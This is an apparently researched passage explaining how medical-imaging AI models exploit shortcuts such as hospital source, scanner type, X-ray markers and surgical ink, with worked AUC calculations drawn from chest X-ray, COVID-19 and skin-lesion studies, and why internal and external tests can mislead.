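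The network trained on both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on the two test sets combined, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai part and 0.733 on the NIH part. Adding the Indiana images to the test set raised the AUC to 0.934, although it was only 0.815 on those images alone. A developer could therefore truthfully report an AUC of 0.934 on 34,257 X-rays from three hospital systems, even though the network's AUC was no higher than 0.815 at any one of them.

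### Why ranking patients by hospital scores 0.86

AUC measures how often a model scores a sick patient above a healthy one. In a pooled test set, the two patients may come from the same hospital or from different hospitals. A model that scores patients by their hospital's pneumonia prevalence can rank most of the pairs from different hospitals correctly without using any information about the patients' lungs.

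At a pneumonia prevalence of 34.2%, the 8,388 Mount Sinai test images include about 2,869 with pneumonia and 5,519 without. At 1.2%, the 22,062 NIH test images include about 265 with pneumonia and 21,797 without. Suppose a model gives every Mount Sinai image the same high score and every NIH image the same low score, so that any two images from the same hospital tie.

| Pair | Pairs (millions) | Share | Credit per pair |
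|---|---|---|---|
| Sick at Mount Sinai, healthy at NIH | 62.5 | 73.0% | 1 |
| Sick and healthy, both at Mount Sinai | 15.8 | 18.5% | ½ |
| Sick and healthy, both at NIH | 5.8 | 6.7% | ½ |
| Sick at NIH, healthy at Mount Sinai | 1.5 | 1.7% | 0 |

The AUC is 0.730 + ½ × (0.185 + 0.067), or about 0.856. Zech and colleagues ran this trivial model after outside reviewers had seen their analysis, and it scored 0.861. The small difference comes from the random split. The accuracy, sensitivity and specificity reported for the Mount Sinai test set imply that about 36% of its images were positive, slightly more than in the whole collection. The formula gives 0.860 at that prevalence.

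The same method accounts for the 0.931. At 36%, the pairs of a sick Mount Sinai patient and a healthy NIH patient make up 73.7% of the total, pairs within Mount Sinai 18.2% and pairs within NIH 6.5%. Now suppose a model puts every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, and within each hospital ranks patients exactly as well as the pooled network did. Its AUC is

0.737 + 0.182 × 0.805 + 0.065 × 0.733 = 0.931

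This matches the pooled network's score of 0.931. The match does not prove that the network sorted patients strictly by hospital, because other orderings can give the same score. But to reach that score, it must have ranked about 98% of the cross-hospital pairs correctly, compared with only 80% of the pairs within Mount Sinai and 73% within NIH.

Some of that advantage may be genuine, since pneumonia may be easier to see in a bedridden inpatient. Even the network trained only on Mount Sinai images ranked about 89% of the cross-hospital pairs correctly by the same calculation. The figure rose to 98% with training on images from both hospitals, when the network could learn how rare pneumonia was among NIH images.

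### Signs of the hospital in the image

This is possible only if the network can tell where an X-ray came from. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify the hospital system, and it was correct for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH test images (99.95%), 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai (99.98%) and 737 of 771 from Indiana (95.6%).

They then looked for the parts of the image that the network used to identify the hospital. Radiology technicians place a small metal token on or near the patient to mark left or right, and the tokens differ between hospitals. The network responded strongly to them, but covering them would not have been enough to hide an image's source. When the researchers divided each of 100 NIH images into a grid of 49 squares, an average of 36 squares were each sufficient for the network to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty, and no image had fewer than 21 such squares.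 The researchers suspected that the network was also detecting subtle differences in how the hospitals take, process and compress their images.

Even within Mount Sinai, a network correctly identified which department had taken each portable X-ray in a test set of 5,805 images from the inpatient wards and 449 from the emergency department. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%), so knowing the department would help predict the diagnosis. The researchers worked out how the network could distinguish the departments only afterwards, by looking through the images. The wards used Konica Minolta machines and the emergency department used Fujifilm ones. The hospital's archive stored the Fujifilm images with distinctive text and inverted colours, so that air appeared white.

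A hospital that trains a model only on its own patients may still have this problem because of differences between its departments. A network trained only at Mount Sinai could still have raised its score by recognising the make of the machine. These cues are shortcuts, meaning that they predict the answer in the development data but have no lasting connection to it. If the emergency department bought machines of a different make, the cue would change even though the patients had not.

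### Changing only the prevalence

A network that can identify which hospital an image came from does not necessarily use that information to predict pneumonia. To test whether it did, Zech and colleagues built five artificial datasets, each with 10,000 patients from NIH and 10,000 from Mount Sinai. Overall pneumonia prevalence was 5% in every dataset and equal in men and women. Only the split of cases between the hospitals varied. They trained a new network on each dataset, then tested it on held-out patients from the same mixture and on the Indiana images.

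The fourth column below gives the AUC a model would get on each mixture if it ranked patients only by hospital. These values are calculated as before and are not from the study.

| Collection | Prevalence at NIH | Prevalence at Mount Sinai | Hospital alone | Internal AUC | Indiana AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH severe | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| NIH mild | 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
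| Balanced | 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| Mount Sinai mild | 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| Mount Sinai severe | 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When prevalence was equal, the internal score almost exactly matched the Indiana score. As the difference in prevalence grew, the internal score rose and the Indiana score fell, whichever hospital had the extra cases. In the most skewed collection, the internal score was 0.258 higher than the Indiana score.

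The rise in internal scores is better supported than the fall at Indiana. All four skewed collections beat the balanced one internally by a statistically significant margin. The fall at Indiana depends on the same 39 cases, and the confidence intervals for the best and worst networks there overlap (0.645 to 0.819 and 0.552 to 0.730). The steady pattern across five collections makes chance a less likely explanation, but the size of the loss is uncertain. Even if the Indiana scores had stayed level, the internal test would have been misleading, because the improvement it showed would not have carried over to Indiana.

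In the natural data, pneumonia was about 28 times as common in one hospital system as in another, a larger imbalance than in the mildly imbalanced collections. In the extreme case, every sick patient comes from one source and every healthy patient from another, as in the data used for some early COVID-19 detectors.

### Why a second hospital made the test less informative

The pooled collection looks better on paper because it has more patients than either hospital alone, a wider range of ages, both very ill inpatients and people with milder illness, and more makes of machine. A reviewer comparing it with a future site on age, sex and type of patient would have more groups to match, so premise 2 would be easier to defend.

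Pooling also created a correlation that neither hospital's data contained. Within the NIH data, an NIH marker does not help identify pneumonia, because every image has one. Once Mount Sinai's images are added, the marker becomes strong evidence against pneumonia. A random split puts this correlation into both the training set and the test set, so the internal test could not detect that pooling had made premise 3 false.

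Pooling hardly changed how well the network separated sick from healthy patients within either hospital. The AUC went from 0.802 to 0.805 at Mount Sinai and from 0.750 to 0.733 at NIH. Only the AUC on the combined test set rose sharply. The pooled network scored higher at Indiana than either single-hospital network, 0.815 against 0.756 and 0.725. Indiana had only 39 cases, so the difference may be luck, but the extra variety in the training data may also have helped. Adding hospitals can improve a model while making its internal test less reliable, so the remedy is to keep the data and change the test.

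The pooled test could also hide harm at one hospital. Zech and colleagues set the alarm threshold separately for each test set so that the network would catch 95% of its pneumonia cases. On the pooled set, specificity was then 71%. If the network ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, this threshold would flag everyone at Mount Sinai but only about 100 of the 265 pneumonia cases at NIH. The reported sensitivity would still be 95%, even though the network missed about three in five cases at NIH.

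At Indiana, the researchers again set the threshold to catch nearly all cases. The pooled network flagged 38 of the 39 patients with pneumonia and about 2,900 of the 3,768 without it, or roughly 76 false alarms for each case it caught. This ratio is high mostly because pneumonia was rare there, but specificity had also dropped to 23%. A screening tool that flags three-quarters of healthy outpatients would save radiologists very little reading.

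Reporting a separate AUC for each hospital would have exposed the problem without discarding any data, because each AUC would compare only patients from the same hospital. Balancing prevalence across hospitals also works, but it discards data and does not remove correlations within a hospital, such as the one between department and pneumonia. Testing at a hospital that supplied no training data is the most direct check, and the researchers recommend using a varied group of such hospitals.

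An external test can fail to reveal a shortcut that exists at every hospital. Doctors treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) by inserting a chest drain, so X-rays labelled with pneumothorax often show a drain. A network that detects drains might score well at hospital after hospital because they all treat the condition the same way. In an emergency department, it would miss untreated patients, who are the ones who need the diagnosis. The data may match the site's scanners and patients perfectly while the task has changed from finding untreated disease to recognising treated disease.

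### Whether newer chest X-ray models still encode the hospital

Most of the public X-ray collections that researchers now use can still be identified from their images. Dack and Dai (2025), in *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, took 100,000 frontal X-rays from each of four collections: the NIH collection, CheXpert from Stanford, MIMIC-CXR from a Boston hospital and PadChest from Spain. They converted the images to one file format and size, cropped them to the lungs and covered the two top corners, where markers usually appear. A standard network, ResNet50, still identified the source with an average F1 score of 99.3 out of 100. (F1 combines the share of a collection's images that the network identifies with the share of those identifications that are correct.) With everything except the heart and lungs blanked out, it scored 99.0.

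The network scored 88.6 even on images that contained only thin outlines of the organs. Outlines have no scanner noise, so the collections must differ in some other way. Dack and Dai suggest unrecorded differences in the patients, and the software that drew the outlines may also behave differently on each collection's images. A network's ability to identify the source therefore reflects both acquisition shift and real differences between populations, and only acquisition shift is an artefact that a developer would always want to remove.

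Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, also trained a near-perfect source classifier on the same four collections. To test diagnosis, they trained seven network designs on each collection and tested them on all four, averaging results over six labels. A DenseNet-161 trained on NIH images had an AUC of 0.921 on NIH test images, 0.723 on PadChest, 0.652 on MIMIC-CXR and 0.516 on CheXpert. No design was robust across all the collections. Their exact figures deserve some caution because they ran every network with a single random seed and results varied widely between designs. The seven networks trained on CheXpert had AUCs from 0.543 to 0.880 on PadChest. Zech and colleagues saw smaller drops, which may reflect different labels and collections.

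Each of these networks was trained for one task. Developers now often start from a foundation model, a large network pretrained once on many images and then frozen. It turns each X-ray into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the developer fits a small classifier to the embeddings. One might expect pretraining on images from several hospitals to remove the differences between them.

The evidence so far, most of it indirect, gives little reason to assume that foundation models remove signs of which hospital an X-ray came from. *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 public models, including RAD-DINO, built for chest X-rays, and the image encoder of Google's MedGemma. For each X-ray, the researchers found the ten images that each model placed closest to it. On average, a pair of models shared only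 9% of these neighbours. Agreement between models depended more on the source collection and the angle of the X-ray than on the disease findings. The researchers also asked two radiologists which of two X-rays was clinically more similar to a third, and no model matched their choices significantly better than chance. The study compares models with each other, so it does not measure how easily a classifier could identify the hospital from one model's embeddings.

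In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) examined MedCLIP, a model trained to match images with text. They attached 17 simple classifiers, called probes, to successive layers of its frozen image network and trained them to detect a collapsed lung or an enlarged heart in NIH and PadChest images. The final probes had a high AUC but poor calibration. Patterns consistent with scanner noise appeared in the earlier layers, and patterns consistent with chest drains appeared in the later ones. This newer kind of model was apparently still picking up the drains that Zech and colleagues had warned about eight years earlier.

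Models for other kinds of medical image raise the same concern. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) tested whether a simple classifier could predict the medical centre from a tissue image's embedding, and concluded that current models are not robust to differences between centres. However, *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (2026) reports that a classifier can identify the site of a brain scan from a network that has had no pretraining. The images themselves contain the signal, so a successful prediction does not by itself show that the network has learned anything about hospitals.

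The safety risk depends on whether the classifier on top uses the signal, which in turn depends on the data the developer fits it to. The classifier can exploit the signal if the hospital predicts the disease in those data, as it did when Zech and colleagues pooled Mount Sinai with NIH, but it has less to gain if prevalence is balanced across hospitals. Pretraining on public data also complicates testing. According to Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues, RAD-DINO's developers list the NIH collection, CheXpert, MIMIC-CXR and PadChest among its pretraining data. If a developer fitted a classifier to RAD-DINO's embeddings of Mount Sinai X-rays, a test on the NIH images would not be truly external, because the underlying network was already trained on images from NIH.

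## COVID-19 detectors trained on chest X-rays from mixed sources

When Zech and colleagues pooled X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai, a network could raise its score by recognising the hospital, because pneumonia was far more common at one than the other. Many COVID-19 detectors had a more extreme version of the same problem. Few COVID-19 X-rays were available in early 2020, so developers took them from one public collection and images of other patients from an older one.

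### A dataset in which the source gives the answer

*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) cites six papers whose detectors were trained on mixed-source data. One of them introduced COVID-Net, and *Mapping COVID-19 Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research in Medical Imaging* ranks it as the most cited paper in its field, with 3,605 citations. DeGrave and her colleagues assembled a similar collection, Dataset I, to find out what such detectors learn. The positive images came from GitHub-COVID, a repository of X-rays cropped from figures in scientific papers or collected from other websites. It held 408 images, 312 of them labelled as COVID-19. Nearly all the negative images were the 112,120 X-rays that NIH published in 2017, before the disease existed.

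A high internal score was predictable from the image sources alone. All 312 positives came from GitHub-COVID, but only 96 of the 112,216 negatives did. A model that scored images only by source would rank the positive image higher in 99.9% of positive-negative pairs and tie in the rest, giving an AUC of 0.9996.

DeGrave and colleagues call this near worst-case confounding, because any consistent difference between the two sources, such as lettering or cropping, predicts the diagnosis almost perfectly. The usual corrections do not work on such data. Importance weighting fails because there are no COVID-19 images from NIH to weight more heavily. Unsupervised domain adaptation trains a network to extract features that do not distinguish the sources, but here those features would not distinguish the diagnoses either.

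### Scores on the other dataset

The researchers also built Dataset II, which they expected to be less confounded. Its 96,270 negative images came from PadChest, a collection from one hospital in Valencia, Spain, and its 1,596 positive images came from several hospitals in the same region. They trained DenseNet-121 networks, the design Zech and colleagues had used, on each dataset and tested them on both. The table shows the preprint's average AUC over five random splits of the data. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in 2021.

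| Trained on | Internal AUC | AUC on the other dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset I (GitHub-COVID and NIH) | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Dataset II (Valencia region) | 0.995 | 0.70 |

DeGrave and colleagues say that the networks trained on Dataset I lost half of their predictive performance. Their AUC was 0.492 above chance (0.5) internally and 0.26 above it externally, a 47% loss of that margin. By the same calculation, the networks trained on Dataset II lost 60%. A 2021 news article from the university's Allen School says that accuracy halved, but the halving was in the AUC's margin above chance.

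A difference in labels might have explained the drop. Images in scientific papers tend to show visible disease, while the Valencia labels came from laboratory tests, and some infected patients have normal-looking lungs. The researchers relabelled the Valencia images, counting one as positive only if a radiologist had also noted signs of COVID-19. Networks trained on these labels scored 0.74 on Dataset I instead of 0.70, a difference smaller than the variation between splits. Simpler networks did not close the gap either. Given these checks, a failure of premise 4, that the task is the same in both places, is unlikely to be the main cause. That leaves a failure of premise 3, that no hidden difference affects the output.

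### Markers, borders and shoulders

To see what the networks were using, DeGrave and colleagues first computed saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel contributes to a prediction. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also frequently highlighted the diaphragm, the edges of the image, the markers for left and right, and arrows drawn on the published images, none of which radiologists normally use to assess COVID-19.

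The researchers then trained a generative adversarial network, a kind of model that produces images, to make negative X-rays resemble positive ones and positive X-rays resemble negative ones. The altered images had cloudier or clearer lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but often also had different markers and different brightness at the image borders. The detectors reliably classified the altered images as the class they had been changed to resemble.

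Saliency maps and generated images only suggest what a detector relies on, so the researchers also edited X-rays directly. They swapped the left-right markers between a COVID-19-positive image and a negative one. The predicted probability of COVID-19 for the negative image rose from about one in a million to about one in two. Of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size, almost none had as large an effect. The positive image's probability fell only from nearly 100% to about 99%, so the network also used other features. When the researchers moved a negative patient's shoulders to the top corners, where they tended to appear in positive images, the probability rose from about 1 in 76,000 to 1 in 120. These edits show that a cue unrelated to disease can greatly change the output, but a few images can't establish how often such a cue decides a diagnosis.

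### Why one region was not enough

Dataset II still took every positive image from one repository and every negative image from another, although the images came from one regional hospital system and one research team had published them. A reviewer would probably have preferred Dataset II for those similarities, but they did not separate an image's source from its label. The repositories also covered different periods, and only one drew on several hospitals.

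One recorded difference was the direction of the X-ray beam. Hospitals usually image patients from back to front, but often from front to back when patients are too ill to go to the standard machine. In Dataset II, 58.1% of the positive images and 4.7% of the negative ones were front-to-back. A model that used only the direction would have an AUC of 0.5 + (0.581 − 0.047) / 2, or 0.77. The pattern was reversed in Dataset I, where 26% of the GitHub-COVID images and 40% of the NIH ones were front-to-back, so the same rule would have an AUC of about 0.43, worse than guessing.

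In *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) tested a better remedy, taking positive and negative X-rays from the same hospitals in the same months. They trained one network on COVIDx, the public mixed-source collection released by the COVID-Net project, and another on about 25,000 X-rays from patients with and without COVID-19 who attended Henry Ford Health, a hospital system in Detroit, between March and October 2020. They tested both networks on three other collections.

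| Trained on | Internal AUC | Wisconsin | Valencia region | Several US institutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Henry Ford | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

Of the two detectors, the one with the better internal scores was the wrong choice. The two training sets were similar in size, so a shortage of images does not explain the difference.

Zhang and colleagues also looked for cues that are harder to see than a marker. They randomly divided 46,894 normal X-rays in half, changed the contrast or sharpness of one half, and trained networks to tell the halves apart. Because all the X-rays were normal and the split was random, the networks could learn only contrast or sharpness. On COVIDx, these networks separated COVID-19 patients from the others with AUCs of 0.81 for contrast and 0.84 for sharpness. On the three external collections, the AUCs were between 0.45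 and 0.56. Researchers can use this method before training a diagnostic model, but it detects only cues they already suspect.

### What an external test proves

The Henry Ford network's steady scores are good evidence that it did not depend on anything peculiar to Henry Ford, but weaker evidence that it detected COVID-19 in the lungs, because it could have relied on practices that many hospitals share.

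A hypothetical model bases its output only on whether an X-ray was taken front to back. Hospital A uses that position for 70% of its COVID-19 patients and 10% of its other patients. Hospital B, in another country, uses it for 66% and 12%. Developers trained the model only on data from hospital A, and its AUC is 0.80 there and 0.77 at hospital B. Most reviewers would regard such a small drop as a success.

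The external test correctly measured the model's performance at hospital B. But the model's alarm indicates only that staff had considered the patient too ill for the standard machine, which they already knew. It misses every infected patient who could stand, about a third of the cases at B. At a walk-in clinic that images everybody standing up, its AUC is 0.5 and it never raises an alarm. Hospital B would have the same problem if it changed its imaging procedure.

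Premise 3 holds for the move from hospital A to hospital B, because both have the same habit, but fails for the move to the clinic. Scoring front-to-back and back-to-front images separately would show that this model does no better than chance in either group (an AUC of 0.5), but someone has to think of splitting the images that way.

Networks can detect cues that carry over from one dataset to another. DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to recognise the patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam, and these reached AUCs of about 0.95 or more on the dataset they had not been trained on. The COVID-19 detectors had already lost half of their performance on external data, and shared cues might account for part of the rest, so the researchers concluded that only a minority of the detectors' performance came from real signs of disease. That inference is reasonable, but they did not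 measure how much of the performance was due to shared cues.

An external test can also mislead if the external data are confounded. In both of DeGrave's datasets, the source of an X-ray almost determines the diagnosis, so a network's score on the other dataset depends partly on whether the sources happen to differ in similar ways in both. The external AUC of 0.76 therefore doesn't estimate performance at any actual hospital, where infected and uninfected patients are X-rayed on the same machines. The collections that Zhang and colleagues used for external testing include infected and uninfected patients from the same institutions, and the COVIDx network scored about 0.6 on them. The comparison is rough because the training data also differed.

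### When a second hospital's data make a model worse

Developers often respond to such failures by adding data from more hospitals. Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, tested this on four public collections, MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert, NIH and PadChest, with nine diagnostic labels. For each label and each ordered pair of hospitals, 108 combinations in all, they trained one network on the first hospital's data and another on data from both, then tested the two networks on held-out patients from both hospitals. This setup should have been the most favorable to pooling, because the test included patients from the hospital that supplied the added data.

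The researchers measured worst-group accuracy. They divided the test patients into four groups, the sick and the healthy at each of two hospitals, and took the model's accuracy in the group where it did worst. An average can hide a failure in one group, as it did in the pooled pneumonia test. Worst-group accuracy fell in 47 of the 108 comparisons (43%). When the researchers kept the number of training images constant, it fell in 51%, so some of the benefit of pooling had come from having more images.

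The likely cause is the shortcut that Zech and colleagues found, in which a network relies on recognising the hospital. If hospital A has more pneumonia than hospital B, such a network will do better on sick patients at A and healthy patients at B, and worse on healthy patients at A and sick patients at B. Better use of real signs of disease should not lower accuracy in any of these four groups. In 37 of the 47 cases that got worse, accuracy changed as this shortcut would lead us to expect.

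The 43% figure is based on accuracy, which depends on the threshold for calling an image positive. The median worst-group accuracy for pneumonia was only 16%, but a hospital could raise it by moving the threshold, without retraining. The study therefore shows how often pooling made a model less accurate for some group at the threshold used, not how often it made the model worse at ranking patients.

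Adding data from another hospital almost always helped with cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) but seldom with pneumonia, although the prevalence of both differed a good deal between hospitals. Compton and colleagues suggest that an enlarged heart is easier to see, so a network gains less from recognising which hospital an X-ray came from. For most diseases, adding data did more harm when the disease was less common at the added hospital than at the original one.

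Discarding healthy patients from one hospital to equalise prevalence helped, but not reliably. In the 47 cases where pooling had hurt performance, balancing improved on the unbalanced pool 45 times, but only 33 of those balanced networks beat the network trained on a single hospital. In the 61 cases where pooling had not hurt performance, balancing made the result worse 26 times, probably because it discarded data.

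Pooling X-rays from several sources can lower a model's score even when COVID-19 is equally common in every source. *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers* (Menéndez Fernández-Miranda, Marqués Fraguela and colleagues, 2024) used 924 X-rays from two hospitals in northern Spain. Half the images in every training and test set showed COVID-19, so neither the hospital nor the machine predicted the diagnosis. When a network was trained on 300 images from one hospital's Fujifilm machine, its AUC fell by 0.098 on images from the same model of machine at the other hospital. It fell by 0.189 on images from that hospital's Carestream machine and by 0.335 on images from its General Electric machine, where the network performed no better than chance.

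The researchers attribute the last drop to the X-ray detector's response function, the rule that converts exposure into pixel values, which is logarithmic in the Fujifilm and Carestream machines and linear in the General Electric one. But the General Electric machine also processed its images differently, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations. Each test set had only 94 images, and only one machine had a linear response.

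The researchers also trained two networks on mixtures of 300 images each. Replacing half of the images with Fujifilm images from the second hospital made no significant difference to the score at the first. Replacing about a third with General Electric images, and splitting the rest between the two hospitals' Fujifilm machines, lowered that score by 0.080. The researchers propose training a separate model for each type of machine, but they did not test this. It might suit a hospital whose equipment rarely changes, but each new type of machine would need its own training images.

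### Whether enough sources would solve it

Adding more hospitals to the training data does not by itself remove the shortcut. Variety can help, and in 61 of Compton's 108 comparisons adding the second hospital did no harm. But suppose half the hospitals in a pool have a prevalence of 10% and the other half 2%, and all supply the same number of images. About 83% of the sick patients and 48% of the healthy ones come from the high-prevalence half. A model that recognised only which half an image came from would have an AUC of 0.5 + (0.83 − 0.48) / 2, or about 0.68, however many hospitals were in the pool. The strength of the shortcut depends on how much prevalence varies between sources, which a developer can calculate before training a model.

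Mixed-source collections are still in use. The training data in *Externally Validated Deep Learning Analysis of Chest Radiographs* include the NIH collection and the COVID-19 Image Data Collection, which DeGrave and colleagues called GitHub-COVID. Some of the public data lack patient identifiers, so images of one patient may appear in both the training and validation sets, as the paper acknowledges. The detector in *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity* relies on a database that combines images from many hospitals and countries. Its evaluation is internal because it splits that same database in two.

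CT scans, which build cross-sectional images from many X-rays, can have the same problem. *Performance of AI Approaches for COVID-19 Diagnosis Using Chest CT Scans* compares 762 scans of COVID-19 patients with 829 scans of patients with other kinds of pneumonia, some taken from 2016 to 2019. The data come from several centres in China and Germany, but a network could still learn to recognise older scans if the hospitals had since changed their machines or settings.

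The method in *Codebook-guided multi-cue normality modeling for pulmonary CT anomaly detection* still separated healthy patients from those with COVID-19 or other pneumonia when all the scans came from one dataset, which is evidence that it did not rely solely on differences between sources. However, most of its normal training scans came from that same dataset. According to the paper, source bias remains possible, and a definitive assessment would need normal and abnormal patients from several institutions, scanned under overlapping protocols, along with tests on sources left out of training or on new patients.

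## Skin-lesion classifiers, skin tone, cameras and ink markings

A doctor can photograph the same mole twice in a minute and change one thing between the pictures, whereas radiologists cannot X-ray a patient again just to see whether another machine would change a model's answer. Dermatology has therefore produced one of the clearest tests of premise 3, that no hidden difference affects the output. Skin models usually do worse at new clinics, but researchers disagree about how much of the drop comes from darker skin and how much from a different mix of conditions or a different camera.

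Many skin classifiers estimate whether a lesion is malignant (cancerous) or benign. Melanoma, the most dangerous common skin cancer, can look like an ordinary mole. Developers train these classifiers mainly on dermoscopic images and clinical photographs. Dermoscopic images are taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifier with its own light that a doctor holds against the skin. Clinical photographs are ordinary pictures, often taken with a phone.

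### Surgical ink

Surgeons often mark a suspicious lesion with gentian violet, a purple ink, before they cut it out. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, Winkler and colleagues (2019) tested how the ink affects a classifier that was approved as a medical device in Europe and trained on more than 120,000 dermoscopic images. They photographed 130 lesions (107 benign moles and 23 melanomas) with and without ink, then cropped the inked images by hand to leave only the lesion. The counts below are calculated from the percentages they report.

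| Images | Melanomas flagged (of 23) | Moles wrongly flagged (of 107) | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 22 | 17 | 84.1% | 0.969 |
| With ink | 23 | 58 | 45.8% | 0.922 |
| With ink, then cropped | 23 | 3 | 97.2% | 0.993 |

Ink markings raised the false-positive rate by 38 percentage points. Both sets of pictures had the same patients, lesions and diagnoses, so these cannot explain the change. DeGrave and colleagues got a similar result by digitally swapping markers on a few X-rays, but here the researchers physically marked every lesion.

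Ink raised the scores of both moles and melanomas, which pushed many moles over the alarm threshold but mostly preserved the ranking. The AUC therefore fell by only 0.047, and a reviewer who looked at nothing else might have seen little to worry about. If a clinic checked 1,000 lesions, 20 of them melanomas, the model would flag about 19 melanomas and 156 moles without ink, so one alarm in nine would be a cancer. With ink, it would flag all 20 melanomas and 531 moles, or one cancer in 28 alarms.

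Winkler and colleagues suggest that ink was more common in the melanoma images used for training, so the model could have learned to use it as a shortcut. This is plausible because surgeons mark suspicious lesions, and heat maps of the model's output also linked the false positives to the ink. If the held-out melanomas had ink too, relying on it would have raised the model's score on an internal test.

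The shortcut does harm only if a clinic's staff mark lesions before photographing them, because the ink then appears in the images and causes many false alarms. Few people would think to include this order of work in a description of a site, and it could differ between two clinics with identical patients and dermatoscopes.

The classifier produced 3 false positives on the cropped images and 17 on the images that never had ink. Something else around the lesions may have been raising the scores, or the model may work better when the lesion fills the frame. The experiment cannot separate these explanations. Winkler and colleagues recommend keeping ink out of images meant for a classifier, which a clinic can do without changing the model.

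Researchers sometimes keep ink out of the data instead. *Deep learning-level melanoma detection*, a study of dermoscopic images from New York and Barcelona, used only 349 of its 668 images. It excluded pictures with hair or surgical ink, pictures of lesions that ran past the edge of the frame, and others that the software could not measure. A test on images cleaned in this way cannot show how a model will do in a clinic where patients have hair and doctors use ink, even if the patients in the data match the clinic's.

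### Phones, dermatoscopes and who takes the picture

Daneshjou, Voldrahalli and colleagues (2021), in *Disparities in Dermatology AI*, trained a classifier on HAM10000, a public collection of 10,015 images taken with a dermatoscope, and tested it on 440 clinical photographs from Stanford's clinics, where staff typically use a phone held about six inches from the skin. At the same threshold, the model detected 68% of cancers in held-out HAM10000 images but only 4% in the photographs. Its AUC also fell from 0.92 to 0.65, so a better threshold would have recovered only part of the lost performance.

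The patients and diagnoses changed along with the camera in that test, so the camera may not explain all of the difference. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis* (Tjiu and Lu, 2025) combined results from 18 studies and found a pooled AUC of 0.90 in specialist clinics, 0.85 in community care and 0.81 for smartphone images. These figures are consistent with phone pictures being harder to classify, but they may also reflect other differences, because they come from different studies of different models and patients.

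*Closing the AI generalisation gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences* (Rikhye, Loh and colleagues, 2025) offers a closer comparison. Their model, developed at Google, ranks 419 possible skin conditions using up to six photographs and 25 items of patient information. They tested it on cases that 22 clinics in the San Francisco Bay Area had sent to Stanford dermatologists between 2015 and 2021. Clinicians took the photographs in about three-quarters of the cases, and patients took them in the rest. The researchers measured top-3 accuracy, the share of cases in which the model's first three conditions included the leading diagnosis of a panel of three dermatologists.

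The model scored 73.6% on clinicians' photographs and 70.7% on patients' photographs, a difference that was not statistically significant. Its internal representation also did not group images by whether a clinician or a patient took them. Rikhye and colleagues take these results as reassurance that one model can serve both kinds of photograph.

The comparison with human doctors makes that less certain. The Stanford dermatologists who had originally handled the cases scored 78.7% on clinicians' photographs and 87.3% on patients', so the model trailed them by 5 points on the first group and 17 on the second. The dermatologists' scores suggest that the patients' cases were easier, and if so, a model unaffected by who took the photograph should have done better on them too. The easier cases may have hidden a real loss of accuracy from the patients' pictures. In the cases where all three panel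 members agreed on the diagnosis, the model scored 82% on clinicians' photographs and 72% on patients', while the dermatologists scored above 90% on both.

The study provides little evidence about hardware. Both groups used phones, and the make of camera was recorded for only about 10% of the data. The researchers saw no appreciable difference between cameras in that portion, and they did not analyse results by device. A hospital can't rely on this study to show that switching to different phones is safe.

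### Skin tone and the Diverse Dermatology Images

Researchers usually describe skin tone with the Fitzpatrick scale, which has six types, from I for pale skin that burns easily to VI for the darkest skin. Dermatologists devised this rough scale to describe how skin reacts to sunlight, and *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* cites comparative work that casts doubt on its validity and repeatability for testing AI.

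Daneshjou and colleagues built the Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI) dataset to test cancer classifiers on light and dark skin. They searched Stanford's records from 2010 to 2020 for Black patients who had had a lesion biopsied, and used the photographs of those with skin types V and VI. They tried to match each lesion to one with the same laboratory diagnosis from a patient with skin type I or II who was of the same sex, within ten years of the same age, and diagnosed in the same three-year period. When there was no exact match, they accepted a similar diagnosis. A pathologist had examined tissue from every lesion, so the labels do not depend on judgments made from photographs.

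The preliminary 2021 version of the dataset had 440 images: 208 of light skin (types I and II), 207 of dark skin (types V and VI) and 25 of the types in between. The published version has 656 images, the number used in *Disease Burden over Skin Tone* (Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues, 2026). The results below are from the preliminary version. All figures are AUCs, and "common" excludes diseases that affect fewer than one person in 10,000.

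| Model | Own test set | DDI, all images | Light skin | Dark skin | Light skin, common | Dark skin, common |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.93–0.94 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| DeepDerm | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| HAM 10000 | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.63 |

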